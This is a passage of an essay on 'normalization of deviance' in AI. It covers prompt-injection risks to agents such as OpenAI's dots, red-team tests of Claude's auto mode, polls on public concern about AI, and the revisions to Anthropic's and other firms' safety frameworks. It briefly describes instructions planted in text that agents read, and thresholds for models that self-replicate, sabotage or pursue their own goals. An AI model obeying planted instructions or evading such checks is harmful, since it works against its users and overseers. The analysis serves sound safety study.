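According to the summary in daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge the problem, and he blames competition for how quickly they release agents anyway. He wants companies to run agents in isolated environments, give them only the access a task needs, and keep people involved in oversight. Willison had worried for some time that nobody would act until an attack caused a large and visible loss.

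The comparison with the Shuttle understates the problem in one respect. Unlike cold weather, thieves choose their targets by what they can gain. They may ignore agents that can only edit text, then start attacking once agents can make payments. A clean record from the first period would then be almost no evidence that agents are safe in the second.

The comparison is too harsh in another respect, at least for the larger companies in 2026. Like NASA, which kept flying while it looked for a fix, they have kept their agents in use, but they also test for attacks rather than relying only on the lack of reported losses. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that agents work with less human oversight and have more room to misread what a user wants. Anthropic's auto mode scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and separately checks what the agent tries to do. Anthropic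 commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. About 6% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode, which OpenAI has since updated.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. But the ten tries at each scenario are probably much alike, and zero successes in 72 independent attempts would only put the rate below about 4%. The testers also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, while a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the current one. The result is good evidence of progress, and much better evidence than a lack of news reports about attacks, but it falls well short of showing that an agent can safely read anything.

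Rehberger's remedies also need some revision, given the experiment with the testers. Keeping a person involved does little good if they approve dangerous commands 86% of the time. Limiting what the agent can reach is more reliable, because it still works when both the person and the automatic check miss something.

### Agents with an inbox and a wallet

Programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of their code, but emails and payments are harder to take back. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that work even when the user is away. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents them as a challenge to Muse, Meta's personal agent.

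*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes agents called dots, each of which has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Between tasks, a dot reads the user's connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. Limiting its access this way is sensible because it reads text from many strangers. But a dot may later act on what it has read, so the limit reduces the danger of instructions planted in that text without removing it.

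OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users decide what dots may do on their own and can write custom rules, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. In the company's examples, dots ask the user before the most important steps. In one, a dot notices that its user forgot to invoice a publication, prepares the invoice, and sends it after he approves. In another, from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot spots a price cut on a television its user has already bought and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

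AI agents face the strictest rule when they make purchases. On 13 November, OpenAI added a digital wallet that lets its Dots agents buy things, at first for American subscribers to its Pro plan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The agent receives a payment token instead of the card details.

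Approving purchases by fingerprint should work better than the prompts in Claude Code, as long as purchases are rare. People understand a price more easily than a line of code, and they see far fewer purchase requests in a day. If a dot made 30 small purchases a week, its user might well start approving them by reflex, and the fingerprint that proves who approved a payment wouldn't show whether they had read the total.

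Access to dots has widened quickly. They became available by default to eligible business customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan on 18 November, unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) recalls that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed the original restriction to the computing power that dots needed and the chance to learn how people used them. OpenAI credited the expansion to greater efficiency, which explains how it could serve more users but is not evidence that dots had proved safe with the first ones. Purchases still needed approval, so that limit remained in place as more people took on the risk.

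Defaults like these matter because most people begin with them. Even among programmers, new users of Claude Code switched off approvals in only about a fifth of sessions. Users of personal agents may also bring trust from earlier chats with AI, though those chats teach them little about how an AI handles money. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same agent architectures, and one of the Replika users already let a companion she described as a spouse guide her diet.

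OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time, and Steele describes giving the agents more control as the eventual goal. Some shops and service providers, however, have banned AI agents from their platforms. OpenAI could follow the FAA's approach to twin-engine airliners and publish in advance the rate of mistaken or fraudulent purchases below which it would let dots buy without asking.

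## Public opinion as AI use has spread

A whole society might grow calmer about AI as more people use it, just as a person who lets an AI agent shop for them has become comfortable with that one product. Research on older technologies gives this idea some support, and pollsters have now asked about AI for long enough to check whether it is happening.

### Twenty-five countries in 2000

*Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) uses an international survey from 2000 in which representative samples in 25 countries rated how much various technologies and activities threatened the environment. The paper compares each country's answers with economic data, mainly from the World Bank, on how widespread each technology was there and how fast it was growing.

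People tended to see less danger in a technology where it was common, a pattern Lima and colleagues call societal normalization. They tended to see more danger where it was growing quickly. Worry was therefore greatest in countries where a technology was still uncommon but growing quickly.

The study covered only one year, so it didn't show people in any country getting used to a technology. Countries where a technology is common are often richer and may have cleaner engines and stricter rules, in which case their people would be right to worry less. The effect also depended on how aware people were of environmental problems, and Lima and colleagues concluded that the spread of a technology did not directly make people less worried.

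AI is becoming common and growing fast at the same time, so the two effects oppose each other, and almost any trend in worry would currently fit the theory. A fairer test will have to wait until growth slows.

### American surveys since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup has asked whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows the share of adults who gave the more negative answer to each question, alongside the share who told Pew they had used ChatGPT.

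| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Use ChatGPT (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 44% |

The wording of Pew's questions varied somewhat. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in 2026 it changed its question about ChatGPT, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Americans and AI 2026*.

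Concern about AI and use of it both rose between 2021 and 2026, but mostly at different times. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Fewer than one adult in five had tried it, so most people had probably formed their opinion from news and conversation. Over the next three years, the share using ChatGPT more than doubled, while concern moved by no more than two points, about what chance could produce.

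In Gallup's surveys, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose by eight points in the year after the 2025 survey, almost back to where it had started. Until then, the figures had supported the theory that familiarity with AI calms people's concerns. Other pollsters also recorded increases over short periods. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

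Many Americans also want AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026, 64% said AI is developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew found 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The polls offered different answer choices, so the three figures do not show a trend.

People may have got used to AI even though concern in Pew's surveys has stayed roughly constant. The systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023, and people might have been much more alarmed if they had encountered them all at once. Habituation may therefore have offset new reasons for concern. It is also possible that most people haven't followed the changes closely, and a single question about concern and excitement can't distinguish between these explanations.

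People have noticed some of AI's progress. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that fewer Americans than in 2023 think AI is worse than people at driving, giving financial advice or giving medical advice. But thinking AI is more capable can also make people worry. In the same poll, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

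### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. People in some of those countries may also use AI more. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) found that around a quarter of American adults used AI daily, compared with over half of British adults.

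British opinion of AI also seems somewhat more favorable than American opinion. Respondents in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) gave an average rating of 56.7 on a scale from 0 (AI creates more harm than benefit) to 100 (more benefit than harm). In Pew's February survey, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. This difference is consistent with Lima and colleagues' normalization effect, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only two countries and the surveys asked different questions.

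Repeated surveys of the same country are more useful, and in two European countries they don't show people becoming less worried about AI. In Germany, where about a third of people use AI at least weekly, the share worried that AI is gaining too much power rose by five points in a year to 49%, according to AIDAQ's *One in three uses AI at least once a week*.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. They asked how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. Acceptance fell significantly in four. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving a decision to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Swiss news coverage of AI tripled during the boom, so people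 heard much more about AI whether or not they used it.

### Why users can be calmer while a country worries more

People who use AI are usually more positive about it than people who don't. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, up from 34% the previous December. Among the 32% who used AI tools at least weekly, however, only 27% expected a negative effect. For the two figures to fit together, the share among everyone else must have been about

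(47 − 0.32 × 27) / 0.68 ≈ 56%.

In Germany, 13% of people who used generative AI saw it as a threat, compared with 37% of those who didn't, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*.

It is tempting to infer that worry will fall as more people become users. An invented country shows why it may not.

| | Share who use AI | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
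|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 25% | 45% | 41% |
| Year 5 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Users were 20 points less worried than non-users in both years, but the country as a whole became more worried. Worry rose by 15 points in both groups, perhaps because of bad news or better models. This increase outweighed the effect of the growth in use, which alone would have lowered the overall figure to 35%.

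The gap also doesn't show that using AI makes people calmer about it, because people who are already calmer may be more likely to start using it. In *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, Schwesig, Brich and colleagues found that people's perception of AI's risks and opportunities predicts their willingness to use it.

Sorting of this kind can mislead anyone who tracks users and non-users separately. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, worry about AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and using AI never changes anyone's mind. If the 20 least worried people start first, users average 10 and non-users 60. Once the next 30 least worried join, users average 25 and non-users 75. Both averages have risen 15 points, although no one's worry has changed and the overall average is still 50.

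Sorting people into users and non-users can't change the average across the whole population, so the national increases that Pew and YouGov recorded need another explanation, such as people changing their minds. Most non-users may also stay away for reasons other than fear. Only 13% of German non-users told AIDAQ that they opposed AI on principle, and most of the rest were content with the tools they already had. But people who see little use for AI may also see little good in it, which would produce much the same gap in opinion between users and non-users.

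Comparing age groups avoids some of the self-selection in comparing users with non-users, because people don't choose their age. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% compared with 28%), so if using AI reduced concern, concern should have fallen most among the young. But the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Worry about jobs may explain much of this increase, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points in the last of those years. Using AI may still have reduced concern among some young adults, but if so, the effect was too weak to show in these figures.

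The gap between users and non-users also depends on the question asked. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and people who never used AI were less concerned. Frequent users may expect more good from AI than other people do and also take its worst dangers more seriously.

### The same people over time

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by questioning the same people before and after they use AI. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) did this with employees of an American state's transport department who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Among employees whom the researchers classed as stable or improved, the share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%. Among those classed as declined, it fell from 67% to 33%. Worries about privacy also fell in both groups.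 But in the first group, a concern that the researchers connect with over-reliance and the loss of skills rose from 20% to 43%.

The fall in worry about accuracy could reflect learning, since employees saw many of Copilot's answers and could check them. They probably had less chance to learn about privacy, because someone who types in data may never find out that it leaked. The new worry about skills also came from experience, so using Copilot changed what people worried about as well as how much they worried. But there was no comparison group of similar employees without Copilot, so some of the change could have come from the news.

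*Tailored to you* found that people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and volunteered more information about themselves. This happened in every group, whichever version of the chatbot people used. Someone can warm to a particular chatbot and still expect AI to be bad for society.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed 114 adults for about 14 months. In the summer of 2024, 69 of them spent five weeks talking to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the others used AI as usual. Dependence did not measurably increase during those five weeks. A year later, the researchers asked about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024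 reported more problematic use, whether they had wanted practical help, entertainment, company or escape. Using AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't tell whether it had grown. The sample was also small, and everyone in it had volunteered for an experiment with AI.

Domestication might also make people less excited and less concerned about AI. A national poll such as Pew's could miss this change, because someone whose excitement and concern have fallen equally can still give the same answer. Panels that question the same people more often should help. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues questioned an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025, and are still analysing the answers.

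### Worried people who use AI anyway

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and about 73% had used it. Even if every unconcerned person was a user, the two groups must overlap by at least

80 + 73 − 100 = 53%.

At least half of Americans have used AI and are also concerned about it. Although 51% had used AI to research a topic, only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In a British survey, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so many people must have been both.

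Knowing more about AI seems to make people both more concerned and more excited about it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, half of the Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be excited (44% compared with 12%). People rated their own knowledge, so some in the first group may have overestimated theirs.

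People who worry about AI can use it without contradicting themselves. A student who gives up ChatGPT loses its help with her essay but does almost nothing to reduce the chance that AI will eliminate jobs or cause a catastrophe. Her use shows that she gains more from it than she loses, but it is little evidence of what risk she thinks society should take. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from behaviour would miss this difference. People also seem to worry less about themselves than about others. Although 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, only 30% of those with a job were concerned about losing their own to it.

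AI use can spread quickly without any change in what people think the rules should be. Daily use of AI for personal activities rose from 14% of American adults to 21% in seven months of 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI also rose, from 69% to 74%.

### Opposition to data centres

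People can also keep using chatbots but resist the spread of AI by objecting to the data centres that run it. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 24% supported one.

Much of this opposition is about local effects. Given three possible reasons, 72% of the opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list included no danger from AI itself, so the poll didn't measure how much such dangers mattered. But a large warehouse with the same bills and noise might have been just as unpopular.

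The answer also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% supported a data centre and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Many supporters evidently would not accept even a small increase in their bills. A resident who uses ChatGPT but opposes a local data centre is refusing a local cost, much of which would fall on someone else if the data centre were built elsewhere.

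### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

The catastrophic risk that people would accept is much harder to quantify. In its 2023 *AI surveys*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction this century. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. These estimates don't show how much risk people would accept, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% may think that even a thousandth of that is too much.

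In the same research, an estimated 68% of adults worried at most a little in daily life about AI's possible negative effects. Since at least half put the chance of extinction at 15% or more, at least 18% must have given an estimate that high and still worried at most a little. The more likely explanation is that people find it hard to feel anything about a probability spread over a century, or that they guessed. Some may have got used to the idea, though they had little time to do so because the surveys came within a year of ChatGPT's launch. YouGov later found that the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

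In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll does not show how much risk voters would accept, because a company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that accepts a 0.001% chance could both call themselves careful.

Pollsters could get closer to a limit on acceptable risk with the method that Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues used in 1978. They would ask people how dangerous AI is and how many times safer it would have to be. The answer would be rough because people's estimates of the danger vary widely. If everyone wanted a hundredfold reduction, the limit would be 0.01% based on the most common estimate from 2023, 0.15% based on the median and 0.26% based on the mean.

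## AI companies' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have not yet asked the public for a usable limit on the catastrophic risk from AI. AI companies wrote most of the existing limits themselves, in their safety frameworks. A framework consists of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards ready before going further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

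Companies date the revisions to their safety frameworks and often list what they changed, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. With the Shuttle, outsiders could make this kind of comparison only after the accident.

### Anthropic's promises in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The lowest of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-1, was for systems such as chess programs that obviously could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

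Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to raise an alarm early, with a sixfold safety buffer. It listed five sample tasks for self-replication, including building a worm that spreads to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. If the next level's safeguards weren't ready by then, staff had to stop training.

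The table follows four parts of the policy through its later versions.

| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Reckless rivals | Loosen only in an extreme emergency | May loosen if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Strongest safeguards become advice to the whole industry |
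| Security | Keep out non-state thieves, then states at the next level | Same aim, but with more insiders left out | Keep existing protections; keeping out states is advice |
| AI that does AI research | A rough guess at what would count | Two thresholds, the lower one at an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at a doubled pace of progress or the replacement of all research staff |

### The pause and the exception for rivals

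In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but said it would consult governments first. If other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

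Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pledge but widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out that, for the exception to apply, a rival no longer had to be a rogue state about to cause a disaster. It only had to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

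On 24 February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the pledge. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until the lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, the case that worries most people.

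In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and Anthropic used it on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Security against thieves

Safeguards on a company's servers can't prevent misuse of a model once someone has stolen its weights. In 2023, Anthropic promised that at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that theft would be expensive for states. Its sketch of ASL-4 called for making theft prohibitively expensive even for a state helped by many of the company's employees and by the model itself.

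On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later the company applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time since 2023, and it did so about a week before it had to comply with the standard.

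Version 3 keeps the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic now recommends security against states, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, to the whole industry and doesn't promise to achieve it alone. To illustrate how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible". That is good evidence against promising level 5, but it is little evidence about level 4, the standard that Williams and Freund identify with the old ASL-4 commitment.

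### A threshold that moved as models approached it

AI that speeds up AI research is a special worry because models could then improve faster than anyone can test them. In 2023 Anthropic offered only a guess at the danger point, a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme. It added a proper threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. A model would cross the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

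On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. That day it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do when it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, in version 3 of its framework, Anthropic abolished the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. It kept only the higher threshold, which it now defined as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

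Later edits made that threshold harder to reach. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Pace is harder to double because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

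In July Anthropic dealt with another ambiguity. If progress without AI's help would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI brings it back up to where it was, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. Version 3.4 doesn't count this as meeting the threshold, because the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw over a long period before AI contributed much. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may stay steady. The definition makes sense, but it means a company can rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

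Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In its August risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had crossed the threshold as of 15 July, and it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to develop the first policy, read the unredacted text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one set of the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the private report that the true figure might exceed two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the models had not yet crossed the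 threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that the threshold had been crossed, based on METR's newer assessment. Four days later, Anthropic declared it met in a filing for its planned share sale, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and did not claim to have observed a doubling from current models. Acting on a forecast is the cautious way to use such a threshold, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can hardly check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

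The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. In 2025, acceleration on this scale required security that could keep out state attackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of its critical development work, AI searches of those logs for problems, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

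### Anthropic's reasons for version 3

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models had appeared before such studies could finish.

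Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm them into acting, but the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic's last reason for loosening its policy was that no company could achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, Anthropic argued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the policy in anticipation of reckless rivals.

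The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from noticing danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause, so staff had an incentive to find that it fell just short. Removing the penalty should make honest reporting easier, and the declaration of November 2026 is some evidence that it did. However, reporting is also easier because nobody is required to act on the result.

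None of these reasons is evidence that the models had become safer. The ambiguity of the tests was arguably a reason for more caution, which is how Anthropic had treated doubt in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model needed them. Dropping the pledge was drift in the sense used for the Shuttle, but Anthropic was unusually open about it, explaining that it was accepting more risk and why.

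### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, has called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" its biggest change. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise just when keeping it might have become expensive. Its defenders can point to the exception for rivals, which had made the pledge conditional since 2024. But that exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding and never corrected them.

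Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 of Anthropic's policy at first, but warmed to it. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though it weakened its commitment to add stronger ones later. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if other companies were careless. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if other companies raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

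They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it thought would leave the field to worse companies. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused. Their main worries were that models with unacceptable risks had become more likely to reach the public, that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still be evaluating itself.

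Their preference for honesty is persuasive as far as it goes, but they treat the pledge as worthless if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it to the letter. Such a pledge can still lead a company to improve its safeguards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original aim of such policies was to make developers work on safeguards with urgency, and by Anthropic's own account the old policy did push it to build better filters against weapons requests. Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of non-binding goals. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met at least one of them in October 2026, when it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks nearly three months ahead of its target. However, that goal was within the company's control, and missing it would not have stopped a release.

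### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the Preparedness Framework it introduced in December 2023, OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. With safeguards taken into account, a model had to score medium or lower to be released and high or lower to be developed further. In April 2025, the day before releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI replaced the scores with two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

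OpenAI's Preparedness Framework raised its top threshold for AI research in the same revision. In 2023, one example of a critical ability was finding and verifying, without human help, a way to double computing efficiency. The measurable version of the threshold in 2025 was achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

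Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. By September 2025 the corresponding threshold no longer included a number and required only that AI progress speed up substantially compared with the past, which leaves the company to decide what is substantial. In February 2025 the company had also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But it made the framework stricter in other ways, adding harmful manipulation to its list of risks and extending safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

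In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic attacks, if it could find no way to reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made this commitment depend on competitors from the start, because it would not cover a model if a competitor's could enable the same attack.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and eight outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and the graders included Stuart Russell,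 who signed that call, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI laws. A panel like this probably marks every company down, though it is less clear that it would rank them in the wrong order. The grades can't be used to tell whether standards are slipping, because the indicators and the panel change between editions.

### How small additions multiply

By 2025 all four companies had a clause that tied their own safeguards to what others did. When companies judge each release by its marginal risk, small additions compound. Under a rule that lets each release add 10% to the existing risk, 20 releases multiply it by

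1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7.

Four companies that each release five models a year would reach that point in twelve months, and all four could show that they had followed the rule. The result depends heavily on what the 10% refers to.

| Rule | Risk after 10 releases | Risk after 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% to the risk present at the time | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| Each release may add 10% of the original risk | 2 times | 3 times |
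| All releases together may add 10% of the original risk | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Anthropic's 2023 footnote took the approach in the middle row. It set a world with search engines and textbooks as the baseline for every model, and excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Only the approach in the bottom row limits total risk, and no company can apply it alone because someone has to add up the risk across all companies.

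The factor of 6.7 illustrates how the rule works. It is not a forecast, because in practice a new model often replaces an old one, defences improve, and nobody can measure 10% of the risk of a pandemic. Anthropic has taken some precautions against the problem. Under version 3.4, it must acknowledge when the risk is high in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. Both would see the risk building up, but they are not required to stop it.

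### Normalization of deviance as an explanation

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that the companies building AI show the same pattern as NASA and Boeing. They describe four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which turns safety work into friction and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution
- false assurance from past success, when people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety
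- structural secrecy, when an organisation's ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them
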